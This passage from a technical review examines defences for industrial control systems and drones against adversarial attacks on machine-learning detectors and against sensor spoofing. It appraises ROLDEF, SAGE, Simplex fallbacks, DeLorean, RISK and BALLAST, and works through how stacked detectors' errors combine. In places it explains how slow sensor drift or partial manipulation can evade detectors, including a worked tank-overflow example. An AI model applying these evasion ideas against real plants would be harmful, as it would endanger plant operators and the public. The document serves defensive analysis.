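The next table gives one network's accuracies on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, with changes of up to 0.15 standard deviations. "Copy" is the FGSM attack that uses a trained copy of the network, and "C&W" is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

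| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Copy | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial training (PGD, many sizes) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Quantisation, 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| FGSM training plus quantisation, 256 levels | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The combined defence in the last row is the team's own proposal. It barely lowers accuracy on clean data and does well in three of the four attack columns, but it still fails against PGD, as the team acknowledges. Results from another of the team's networks raise further doubt. With the largest input changes, the combined defence kept an accuracy of 0.84 against FGSM attacks that used full knowledge of the network, but only 0.52 against attacks built on the copy. An attacker who knows less should not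 do better, and when one does, the defence has usually hidden which input changes would fool the network without removing the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this fault.

### ROLDEF: cleaning only what looks manipulated

If cleaning inputs helps under attack but hurts otherwise, the obvious remedy is to clean only the manipulated ones. *ROLDEF* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2024) takes this approach for industrial networks. It uses the X-IIoTID dataset, which combines network traffic, device logs and physical measurements recorded between December 2019 and March 2020. The dataset covers 18 kinds of intrusion, from scanning to ransomware. The detector has to recognise these intrusions while a separate attacker manipulates the records to make it fail.

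This attacker works without access to the detector. It trains its own neural network, uses one of four related methods (FGSM, a randomised version of it, PGD and a momentum version) to compute changes that fool that network, and sends the altered records to the real detector. The tests covered six types of detector, including decision trees, logistic regression and a deep neural network.

They trained four denoising autoencoders, one for each attack method, on half clean and half manipulated data. At first they cleaned every time window. In a stream where half the windows were manipulated, all four autoencoders gave a worse F1 score than no defence, because the damage to clean windows outweighed the gain on manipulated ones, so they added a gate.

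The gate reuses one of the autoencoders. It passes a window of M records through the autoencoder and averages the difference between what went in and what came out:

δ̂ = (|x₁ − x′₁| + … + |x_M − x′_M|) / M.

If δ̂ is at most 0.01, ROLDEF sends the window straight to the detector. Otherwise it passes the window through all four autoencoders, runs the detector on each version, and keeps the version on which the detector performs best.

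Averaged over the six detectors, F1 was 114% higher than with no defence and 50% higher than with adversarial training. The extra computing took 0.09 milliseconds per record, not counting the wait for data, since the detector receives a window only once it is complete. The team split its test data into 20 windows. X-IIoTID has about 800,000 records, so if a fifth of them served as test data, each window held about 8,000. On the tank, with one reading a second, a window of that length would take more than two hours to collect, and the water would have overflowed long before then.

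### What the gains consist of

The average of 50% depends mostly on one detector, the deep neural network, for which ROLDEF's average gain over adversarial training was 243%. For the other five detectors, the gain ranged from 3.5% to 29%, with a mean of about 12%. The neural network's F1 scores, in per cent, show where its gain came from.

| Share of windows manipulated | Adversarial training | ROLDEF |
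|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| 50% | 18.5 | 58.9 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 73.2 |
| None | 15.8 | 85.6 |

ROLDEF's advantage over adversarial training was largest on clean data. When every window was manipulated, the two defences had nearly the same F1, and adversarial training had the higher accuracy, 73% against 65%. The 50% gain over adversarial training therefore mostly reflects how badly this adversarially trained network did on clean data. Its F1 of 15.8 there is far worse than the 13-point loss of accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman process, which suggests that the training suited this network poorly. The gain over no defence is more reliable, although it falls from 114% to about 49% without the neural network.

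The choice of autoencoder raises a more basic problem. Gungor and colleagues write that the detector outputs performance metrics for each of the four cleaned versions and that the system picks the best one for each window. But computing accuracy and F1 requires labels showing which records were intrusions, and a live plant doesn't have them. As described, then, the published scores assume a choice that no operator could make. A plant could fix one autoencoder in advance, but the paper gives no scores for that version with the gate in place.

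The test also favoured the defence in other ways. The manipulations varied in size, but they came from the same four methods used to produce the autoencoders' training data. The attacker was static. Each window was either entirely clean or entirely manipulated, which suits a gate that averages over the window. Suppose clean records differ from their rebuilt versions by 0.005 on average and manipulated ones by 0.1. An attacker who alters 400 records in a window of 8,000, or 5%, then produces an average of 0.00975, which is just under the threshold and triggers no cleaning.

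Finally, the attacker could change the records in ways that might be impossible in practice. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* stresses that realistic manipulation has to obey the constraints of the process, which makes the attacker's options very different from those in image research. Gungor and colleagues describe no such constraint, so their attacker could be unrealistically strong in some respects, and the test may be biased against the defence as well as in its favour.

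### The gate's own errors

A gate sorts inputs into suspicious and harmless, so it has a detection rate and a false alarm rate like any other detector. The figures from the Tennessee Eastman benchmark give an idea of what these rates do. The undefended network is right on 90% of clean inputs and 36% of inputs manipulated with PGD. For the adversarially trained network, the figures are 77% and 75%. Suppose a gate sends whatever it flags to the trained network and everything else to the undefended one. If it flags a share d of manipulated inputs and a share q of clean ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the networks, then

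accuracy on clean inputs = 0.90 − 0.13q,
accuracy on manipulated inputs = 0.36 + 0.39d.

| Arrangement | Clean inputs | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network only | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Perfect gate | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gate with d = 0.9, q = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Gate with d = 0.5, q = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Gate with d = 0, q = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

The gate's misses matter much more than its false alarms. A false alarm only sends a clean input to a slightly less accurate network, without calling an operator. Even if the gate flagged half of all clean inputs, clean accuracy would still be about 0.84, so engineers can set a sensitive threshold. But an attack that the gate misses reaches the undefended network. These misses would barely change overall accuracy. If one input in a thousand is manipulated, a gate that catches 90% of manipulated inputs and one that catches none would differ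 in overall accuracy by less than 0.04 percentage points.

Meskini and colleagues tested how well several real gates detect manipulation, using the charging records and sensor data from a simulated clean room. Gates trained only on unmanipulated data, including one that relied on reconstruction error like ROLDEF's gate, scored an F1 of 0.28 to 0.42. A tree-based classifier trained on manipulated examples scored 0.93 to 0.99 and took less than a tenth of a millisecond. It also recognised an attack method absent from its training data, but all four methods in the study use gradients in similar ways, and Meskini and colleagues left other kinds of attack for future work.

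Another approach is to compare the outputs of an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, describe a gate by Debicha and colleagues that does this, but they object that it relies on known attack patterns.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine three warning signs: the uncertainty of six classifiers, the disagreement among them, and the input's distance from normal data, measured with the same kind of weighted distance as in the chi-squared test. They score each sign by the probability that a manipulated input ranks above a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Single signs scored between 0.138 and 0.549, and a weighted combination scored 0.971. They conclude that no single sign is adequate. Their figures partly contradict this, since a sign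 that scores 0.138 would score 0.862 if its ranking were reversed.

To save time, the system classifies an input immediately if the six classifiers are confident and largely agree. Only the remaining inputs get the full check, which has a threshold set to flag 10% of clean ones. A manipulation that makes all six classifiers confidently wrong therefore escapes the check.

Theory also gives reason to distrust a gate that looks nearly perfect. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a reliable detector of manipulations up to size ε could build a similarly reliable classifier for manipulations up to ε/2. The classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the suspect input for a version that the detector accepts. One exists because the original, unmanipulated input lies in that range. Any version the search finds is at most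 ε from the original, so the detector's guarantee covers it, and its label must be correct. The search is too slow to be practical, but the result lets researchers check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The proof concerns detectors that catch every manipulation of a given size, including those designed against them, so a gate may still work well against an attacker who does not adapt to it.

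### SAGE: learning which defence to use

Two of ROLDEF's developers later worked on *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't need to be given the right answer in operation. The team assembled ten defences, including several forms of adversarial training, noise injection and input rounding. They manipulated test data with nine attack methods, recorded which defence did best on each sample, and trained a classifier to predict that choice from the sample alone. In use, the classifier chooses one defence for each record, and that defence classifies it, all in about one millisecond.

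The paper calls the best choice in hindsight the "Oracle" and considers it infeasible because a live system would have to run every defence on every input. ROLDEF makes a choice of this kind among its four autoencoders. On X-IIoTID, the oracle averaged an F1 of 95.9, compared with 80.3 for the best single defence, so choosing in hindsight can raise F1 by more than 15 points. SAGE, which has to predict the best choice, averaged 84.9.

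The SAGE paper's abstract reports an average F1 improvement of 201% over the best existing defences. This figure comes from one of the four datasets, WUSTL-IIoT, where the average F1 rose only from 59.5 to 61.4. The 201% is an average of nine percentage gains, one for each attack method, and nearly all of it comes from DeepFool. Against that attack, the best single defence scored 2.1 and SAGE scored 40.5, a gain of about 1,800%. SAGE did worse than the single defence against five of the other eight methods. On the other three datasets, the average F1 rose by 3.0 to 8.8 points, a modest but useful gain. SAGE lowered performance on clean data only slightly, scoring 98.2 on X-IIoTID against 98.4 for the undefended detector.

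Chen and colleagues also tested SAGE on attack methods withheld from its training, which the ROLDEF study did not do. Withholding DeepFool cut F1 against it on WUSTL-IIoT from 36.2 to 1.0, so choosing among ten defences gave almost no protection. On another dataset, withholding CaFA cut F1 against it from 70.5 to 31.1. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the average over all methods fell by only 1.2 to 5.5 points when they withheld three of them. That average understates the risk from attackers who can choose their method, because they will look for one that was missing from the selector's training data.

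### A detector that trains against its own attacker

One response is to keep producing new attacks to train the detector on. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) pairs a detector with a search program that attacks the plant by changing commands, sensor readings and controller settings. The program favours attacks that differ from earlier ones and push the process towards its safety limits. Whenever the detector misses an attack or raises a false alarm, the team adds that run to its training data. The team also keeps a small set of representative examples to stop the detector from forgetting older attacks, and resets parts of the network that have stopped contributing. On the Tennessee Eastman process, these measures together cut the number of recorded runs needed from 224 to 68.

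The team then tried 103 new attacks that had forced the simulated plant to shut down. The evolved detector caught 86.4% of them, missing 14, and raised false alarms in 6.8% of the runs. Three established prediction-based detectors caught all 103 but raised false alarms in 35% to 37% of the runs. Those detectors might also have produced fewer false alarms with higher thresholds, so a fair comparison would hold all the detectors to the same false alarm limit, as Blakely did. The paper's claim of "up to 2.7×" better detection comes from a second testbed, a robot arm that stacks plastic blocks. There the evolved detector caught 38 of 44 new attacks and the best alternative caught 14. Neither raised any false alarms.

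On the chemical process, the detector raises an alarm only after 100 consecutive suspicious windows. The fastest attack shut the plant down within 346 data points, so if the windows advance one point at a time, confirming that attack takes nearly a third of the time before shutdown.

The 103 new attacks came from the same search program as the training attacks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the program's attacks may not cover everything an intelligent attacker would try, and SAGE's results on withheld methods suggest that detection could drop sharply against an attack the program would not find.

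## The fallback layer: safe control, shutdown and recovery

After an alarm, something or someone has to keep the physical process safe. This can be a simpler controller, the normal controller running on estimated readings, a separate shutdown system or a human operator. All four need time to act, and each relies on equipment or information that an attacker may also have compromised.

### A simpler controller in reserve

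The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller, often too complex to verify, with a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the backup when the plant gets too close to an unsafe state.

How close the plant can safely get to a limit depends on what the backup can still do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the backup, taking over at that point, keeps the plant within those limits from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable, because physical systems have inertia. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

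In the tank, every level up to 1,000 mm is admissible, and the backup closes the valve. Suppose closing it takes 20 seconds and, in the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve is shut. The level can then rise another 20 mm, so the highest recoverable level with the valve fully open is 980 mm.

The decision module has to act before the level gets there. It should switch to the backup when

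h + e + v(Δt + τ) > h_R.

Here h is the measured level, e is the largest amount by which the true level can exceed h, and v is the fastest rate at which the level can rise. Δt is the time between checks, τ is the delay between a reading and the moment the backup takes over, and h_R is the highest recoverable level. The 2020 paper describes a common rule that uses only the fastest rate of change and the length of one time step, which corresponds to vΔt. The other terms allow for imperfect sensors and slow alarms.

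With v at 1 mm per second, a check every second, an error of up to 5 mm and a 60-second delay while a detector confirms its alarm, the module must switch at 980 − 5 − 61 = 914 mm. Each further second of delay lowers that level by 1 mm. At a delay of 474 seconds it reaches the normal level of 500 mm, so the backup would have to run all the time.

Finding the recoverable states is the hard part for a plant with many variables. Engineers can calculate them in advance, which makes the checks fast. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such checks become conservative when the calculated region is too small, so the backup takes over unnecessarily. The method in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks commands while the system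 runs, so nobody has to prove the backup safe beforehand. In one case study, it provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the backup and the decision module both run correctly, and the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A falsified sensor is a different kind of fault because it misleads the decision module as well as the complex controller.

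If an attacker knows the cumulative-sum test described in the detection section, the error e, previously a constant 5 mm, can reach 5 + 0.2k millimetres after k seconds. With the tank's reported level at 500 mm and the same 60-second delay, the switching condition is met after about 2,070 seconds. A cautious decision module would therefore have to close the valve about 34 minutes after the last trustworthy measurement, whatever the sensor reported, unless someone measured the level again by other means.

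### One limit, two sensors

A cheap float switch can provide that other measurement. Suppose the tank has one at 0.9 m, with its own wiring. When the level reaches the switch, it cuts the power to a valve, and a spring closes the valve. The attacker uses the slow drift from the detection section, in which the true level rises by 0.2 mm per second while the reported level stays at 500 mm.

| Time | True level if nothing closes the valve | Reported level |
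|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 500 mm | 500 mm |
| 1,000 s | 700 mm | 500 mm |
| 2,000 s | 900 mm | 500 mm |
| 2,500 s | 1,000 mm (overflow) | 500 mm |

The water lifts the float after 400 mm / 0.2 mm per second = 2,000 seconds, which is 500 seconds before the overflow. Even if the attacker opened the valve fully at that moment, the level would rise only another 20 mm before it closed. The float switch works whether or not the attack has been detected. After 400 seconds, it would also stop the faster attack, which raises the level by 1 mm per second.

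If the float switch were replaced with code in the controller that closes the same valve when the level exceeds the same 900 mm threshold, the tank would overflow. Engineers could prove the code correct, but it reads the level sensor, which reports 500 mm throughout, so it would never close the valve.

The two limits differ only in where their information comes from. A second program that reads the same sensor protects against mistakes in the first program, but not against a false reading. The float switch shares less with the controller, but it still shares the valve. If the valve jams open, neither limit helps, so a cautious designer would add a second valve in the same pipe.

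Many published safety mechanisms resemble the software limit. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that traditional safety monitors often assume that the system's estimate of its own state is correct. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to detect when fog or a dirty lens makes a road-sign classifier unreliable. Their monitor receives the same images as the classifier. This works for fog, which is visible in the images, but an attacker who can alter the images can try to deceive both models at once.

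*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in drones. Safety filters block any command that would take the drone outside set limits. But if false satellite navigation readings shift the drone's estimate of where it is, each command looks harmless, and together the commands take the drone somewhere dangerous.

Designers usually build the backup differently from the main system so that the two are less likely to fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of the same learned component tend to share design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces these shared failures. Only different types of sensor help against an attack on sensors.

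Industrial plants apply this principle in safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves and exist only to shut the process down. These systems have to be separate in practice as well as in design, since attackers have targeted one directly with the Triton malware.

### Running on estimates

Shutting down stops the plant's useful work. If only one sensor is suspect, the controller can instead ignore it and calculate what it should be reading. Engineers call this calculated reading a virtual sensor. For the tank, the controller would start from the last trusted level and keep adding inflow and subtracting outflow.

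Errors in the flow meter and in the starting level limit this method. If the meter is wrong by 0.1 litres per second, the estimate drifts by 0.1 mm per second, and a tank that seems steady at 0.5 m could overflow in 83 minutes. If the slow attack has already run for 1,000 seconds when someone discovers it, the true level is 200 mm above the reported one, and an estimate that starts from the latest reading carries that error forward.

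*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents DeLorean, a recovery system that stores a vehicle's recent states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. When a detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and starts recovery from the previous one. It identifies which sensors the attack has affected and projects their last trusted values forward with a model of the vehicle's motion. It keeps using live readings from the other sensors.

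The next table gives the percentage of simulated missions that succeeded with DeLorean and with two earlier methods. PID-Piper relies on a model of the vehicle. LQR-O treats every sensor as compromised and ignores them all.

| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

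PID-Piper works perfectly against an attack on one type of sensor, but every vehicle that used it crashed when the attack covered three types. DeLorean does better than LQR-O as long as some sensors remain trustworthy. When the attack covers all five types, the two methods do the same thing and get the same result. Identifying the compromised sensors therefore helps by letting the vehicle keep using readings from the others.

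In tests on three real drones and a ground rover, DeLorean succeeded in 92.5% of missions. The success rate fell to 80% when the attack covered all five types of sensor. No vehicle crashed, and the failed missions ended 15.6 m from the target on average. The researchers added the false sensor values in software, as most such studies do.

"Success" here means finishing within 10 m of the destination without crashing or stalling. *SpecGuard* (2024), another study of recovery in robotic vehicles, sets the limit at 5 m. A drone that lands 8 m from its target would meet only the looser limit, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Whether either distance is safe depends on what is near the landing spot.

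DeLorean's windows are long because slow attacks take time to detect. The detector took up to 3.3 seconds to catch an attack that added a constant error to all the sensors, but 15 to 18 seconds to catch a persistent false satellite position. An attacker who knows the window length can try to outlast it. In one simulated test, a gradually growing error escaped detection in the first window, pushed the drone 3.28 m off course and corrupted the stored states. DeLorean still recovered because the corruption was small, but the tests covered only three such patterns on one simulated drone.

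Slower attacks leave larger errors. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false satellite signals that shift a whole swarm of drones together. The distances between the drones stay the same, so they can't detect the attack by comparing positions. In simulation, a drift of up to one centimetre per second for 400 seconds produced an error of 3.6 m. Recovery based on independent position references kept every drone's error to about 0.5 m.

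Like the float switch, though, this fallback depended on a separate source of information, so the references had to stay independent. When all of them drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple test based on their median detected it only 12% of the time. Comparing the references with an earlier, clean period raised the detection rate to 97%.

*ARMOR* avoids switching to a fallback. Dash and colleagues first trained a drone controller in simulation with full information about each attack, including which sensor it affected and by how much. They then trained a second network to reproduce the controller's internal representation of the drone's state from past sensor readings alone. The controller uses this reproduced representation all the time, whether or not there is an attack. In the team's experiments, it kept drones safer than conventional methods did and coped better with kinds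 of attack that were absent from its training. Because there is no switch, the controller doesn't have to wait for an alarm, and a false alarm can't trigger a fallback. But nobody has proved that the learned controller is safe, and the backup in a Simplex system is meant to provide that guarantee.

### Detected, but too late

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, asked whether a plant could still be saved once the alarm sounds, the point at which most detector researchers count an attack as defeated. Their program reads a plant's control code, alarm rules and recovery procedures, uses a language model to propose manipulations, and runs each one on a software copy of the controllers. They then confirmed the results on three testbeds: a miniature factory, a chemical process and a water-treatment process.

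In 392 of 517 attack scenarios (76%), the plant's own recovery procedure could no longer bring it back safely. In 222 of these, the procedure was too slow or too weak. In the other 170, carrying it out caused a new hazard. The attacker did not disable the alarm or the recovery procedure, and stopped interfering as soon as the alarm sounded.

One case closely resembles the tank in this report. The water level normally stands at 80 units, the alarm sounds at 90, and the tank holds 100. The attack makes the level rise so fast that it has reached 96 by the time recovery begins. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, during which the level climbs by 1.5 units per second. It peaks at about 100.5, so the tank overflows even though the alarm and the response were both correct. The engineers had based the switching condition on an alarm level that suited the normal rate of rise rather than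 the fastest possible one.

Abbas and colleagues tried two newer and better detectors, but 72% of the attacks that the first detected and 80% of those that the second detected were already past recovery by then. Changing the plant's settings helped more. The team made alarms sound earlier, limited how fast equipment could change, and added intermediate recovery steps, which together reduced the number of unrecoverable scenarios from 392 to 111.

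These percentages do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because the program searches for unrecoverable states and so finds many. Only 7% and 8% of the attacks generated by two older tools led to such states. The testbeds had no separate safety systems, and an automated program carried out the recovery without the delay of a human operator. The team also tested the improved settings on the same scenarios as before, not on new ones designed against them. However, the team found one such weakness in a working fertiliser plant, and the plant's engineers confirmed it.

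*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) turns this into a design requirement. It models the plant as a set of states linked by events. For every state in which the plant can detect an attack, the designer must find a path back to a safe region, and the attacker must be unable to interfere along the way. The second condition is stricter than the assumption in *RISK*, where the attacker loses access when the alarm sounds. If the attacker can still reach the valve after the alarm, a recovery plan that relies on the valve may fail even with plenty of time left.

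### Where stopping is dangerous

For the tank, the safe action is simply to close the valve. No water then enters, so the tank will not overflow. It can stay that way for hours, although the people who depend on the water may suffer.

A drone has no such resting state in the air, because it falls if its motors stop. Aircraft therefore need a fallback that keeps them flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a predefined manoeuvre, which is safe near the ground but might not be beneath another aircraft.

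A power grid is harder still, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. When operators disconnect a line, its current moves to other lines, which may then overload. A protective shutdown that makes one substation safe can therefore endanger neighbouring ones, and a hospital that loses power may be worse off than with an unreliable supply.

Even within one factory, the right action depends on the state of the system at the time. In another case from *RISK*, two robots take turns using a kiln, and an attacker narrows the gap between them. Slowing down gradually no longer prevents a collision. An emergency stop might, but it can make a robot drop its workpiece. In the chemical process, the standard response to an overheating reactor is to add cooling and vent gas to a scrubber, a device that neutralises it. But the attack has already strained the system so much that the extra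 gas may escape untreated.

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, point to a related gap in earlier recovery methods, including their own. Those methods steer a drone to a safe area chosen before the flight, so recovery fails if nobody has loaded such an area or if a crowd has since gathered there. The team proposes using a model that understands images and text to pick a landing place during the flight, for example by preferring an empty roof to a crowded one. They warn that the model may choose a place that is unsafe or out of reach, and plan a separate program to check the choice. The proposal has no test results yet, and it would add a camera input that an attacker could try to deceive.

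When no automatic action is clearly safe, people have to decide. They can weigh circumstances that no designer foresaw, but they need time and accurate information about the plant. If an operator responds to the tank's alarm by checking the control-room screen, it shows the same false 500 mm reading that the controller receives. The operator can get an independent measurement by walking to the tank and looking inside. The walk may take ten minutes, which is too long for the fast attack but easily short enough for the slow one.

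### What a false trigger costs

Every automatic fallback sometimes acts when nothing is wrong. Suppose the tank holds 500 litres at its normal level and supplies half a litre per second, so it lasts nearly 17 minutes without being refilled. Customers won't notice if a false trigger closes the valve for ten minutes, but they will run out of water if it stays closed for half an hour.

Frequency matters as much as duration. The stricter chi-squared test of the detection section raised one false alarm a day. If each one closed the valve for ten minutes, the valve would be shut for about 61 hours a year. If attacks that the fallback would stop occur a times a year and cause harm H, and false triggers occur f times a year at a cost of C each, the automatic response pays for itself only if

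aH > fC.

With one false trigger a day and one such attack every ten years, the harm from an attack (H) must exceed 3,650 times the harm from a false trigger (C). That may be true when an attack would flood a pump room and a false trigger causes a ten-minute closure. It is much less likely for a drone, because an unnecessary emergency landing can destroy the vehicle, making C nearly as large as H.

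The design of the fallback affects both f and C. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* used simulated wind to provoke false alarms. Methods that only compared the sensors with a model started an unnecessary recovery in 15% to 20% of missions and delayed them by more than 10% on average. DeLorean, the paper's method, checks whether the disturbance persists over several steps before it identifies a sensor as the cause. It started an unnecessary recovery in 5% of missions, with a delay of about 1%. Each method was tested on only 20 missions, so 5% is a single mission, and the difference in frequency could be partly due to chance. Recovery from real attacks also used 14% to 22% more battery, which a drone near the end of its range may not have.

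A graded response is another way to lower C. In an example from Vardal and colleagues, a vehicle drives normally while the monitor estimates that the sign classifier is more than 70% accurate. Between 40% and 70%, the vehicle only slows down, which gives the camera more time to collect images. Below 40%, it stops or hands control to a person. Slowing down by mistake delays the trip by only a few minutes, so engineers can set that threshold sensitively and require stronger evidence for stopping or handing over control. The simplest measure may be to keep the backup from stepping in too readily. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design in which the backup passes some information to the main controller for this purpose. In any design, a monitor has fewer failures to prevent as the controller it watches improves, but its false triggers continue.

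This arithmetic doesn't hold if an attacker can cause false triggers, because f then depends on how often the attacker does so instead of on sensor noise. An attacker would have to raise the water or reach the float to trip the tank's float switch, but a burst of suspicious traffic might be enough to cause a shutdown that follows a network alarm.

### Checking a defence before using it

If a defensive action can cause harm, the plant can test it on a model first. *BALLAST*, from October 2026, does this for a defence that keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's controllers so that an intruder can't map the network. Each change can delay or lose messages. If that happens while a valve or pump is switching, the device may stay in the wrong position for a moment too long.

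Before each address change, a learned model of the plant forecasts the next ten seconds. The system widens the forecast by the model's usual error plus a safety margin. If the widened forecast leaves the safe range, for example a tank level between 500 and 800 mm, the system rejects the change and keeps the old addresses for another interval. This veto is easy to apply because keeping the old addresses is safe and only gives the intruder a little more time. Vetoing a command to close the valve of a tank under attack would be harder, because leaving the valve open could also cause harm.

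The team tested the system on a simulation of the SWaT water plant, in 50 runs of half an hour each.

| System | Safety limits broken, in 50 runs | Share of the intruder's probes that reached a controller |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 99.5% |
| Closest rival, which does not check the plant | 5 | 12.4% |
| *BALLAST* | 0 | 14.8% |

Without the veto, the same system broke the safety limits eight times. The veto blocked about 10% of the proposed changes, which explains why the intruder's probes succeeded slightly more often than against the rival. That seems a good trade-off for a water plant, where breaking a safety limit can damage equipment.

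Fifty half-hour runs without breaking a limit are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% per run. At that rate, a plant operating all year (17,520 half-hours) would break a limit about a thousand times. The rival broke a limit in five runs, but the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). All the results come from emulated networks and a simulated plant, and some commercial network switches install new addresses far more slowly than the emulation did.

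The paper acknowledges that it does not compare the forecast with a much simpler rule. An address change disturbs the network for a fraction of a second, while a tank takes minutes to fill, so checking that the level is currently near its normal value might work nearly as well as a neural network's forecast.

A model of the plant also goes out of date. When the team gave the model a pump efficiency 10% below the true one, the plant exceeded its limits once in 50 runs. With several such errors combined, it did so five times, as often as with the rival method that makes no check. According to the paper, "a drifting plant loses security silently while appearing safe". With the outdated model, the system blocked more of the address changes and flagged 78% of the intruder's stray probes, down from 94%.

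## How the errors of stacked layers combine

How often the whole stack fails depends on each detector's miss rate and false alarm rate, on the alarm rule, and on whether the detectors make mistakes on the same inputs. Testing each detector separately cannot show whether their mistakes overlap, so a plant owner cannot predict the stack's failure rate from those tests alone.

### Three alarm rules under independence

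The arithmetic is simplest when the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. If two such detectors miss attacks at rates m₁ and m₂ and raise false alarms at rates f₁ and f₂, the chance that both miss an attack is m₁m₂, and the chance that both raise a false alarm is f₁f₂.

Under the any-alarm rule, an attack escapes only if both detectors miss it, but one mistaken flag is enough for a false alarm:

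miss rate = m₁m₂,
false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

Under the all-alarm rule, one miss lets the attack through, but a false alarm needs two mistaken flags at once:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂),
false alarm rate = f₁f₂.

Voting is a compromise. With three detectors, the stack can raise an alarm when at least two of them flag a window. It then misses an attack if exactly two detectors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. If each has the miss rate m,

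miss rate = 3m²(1 − m) + m³,

and the false alarm rate follows from the same formula with f in place of m.

The next table applies these formulas to detectors that each check one window per second, miss 10% of attacks, and raise false alarms in 1% of harmless windows.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% | 864 |
| Two, any-alarm rule | 1% | 1.99% | 1,719 |
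| Two, all-alarm rule | 19% | 0.01% | 9 |
| Three, any-alarm rule | 0.1% | 2.97% | 2,566 |
| Three, two-of-three vote | 2.8% | 0.03% | 26 |

Only the vote lowers both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The any-alarm rule reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the all-alarm rule does the reverse.

### When the errors overlap

Without independence, the chance that two detectors both miss an attack is

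joint miss rate = m₁ × conditional miss rate of detector 2,

where the conditional miss rate is how often detector 2 misses the attacks that detector 1 has already missed. For the detectors in the table, it is 10% if their errors are independent, 100% if they miss exactly the same attacks, and zero if each catches everything the other misses. An owner who knows only the separate rates can therefore give only a range for the stack.

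| Arrangement | Attacks missed if independent | Possible range | False alarm rate if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, any-alarm rule | 1% | 0–10% | 1.99% | 1–2% |
| Two, all-alarm rule | 19% | 10–20% | 0.01% | 0–1% |
| Three, two-of-three vote | 2.8% | 0–15% | 0.03% | 0–1.5% |

Each two-detector rule is most sensitive to overlap in the error it is meant to reduce. Engineers choose the any-alarm rule to reduce misses and the all-alarm rule to reduce false alarms, but overlap can eliminate either gain. Under the any-alarm rule, this can happen with little change in false alarms.

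A two-of-three vote can even do worse than a single detector. Suppose detectors A and B both miss one 5% of attacks, B and C both miss a different 5%, and A and C both miss a third 5%. Each detector misses 10% of attacks, as would three identical copies of it voting together, but the vote among A, B and C misses 15%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the same effect in ordinary software, where three separately written programs can do worse in a two-of-three vote than three copies of one program.

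### A design that multiplies 0.8% by 4.5%

*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered defence for networked medical devices such as infusion pumps and pacemakers. One layer is a "digital twin", a small neural network that reconstructs a device's traffic and uses the reconstruction error as a score. Another is a classifier that labels each window of traffic as harmless or a particular type of attack. The system uses an all-alarm rule, flagging a window only if the twin's score passes a threshold and the classifier names an attack.

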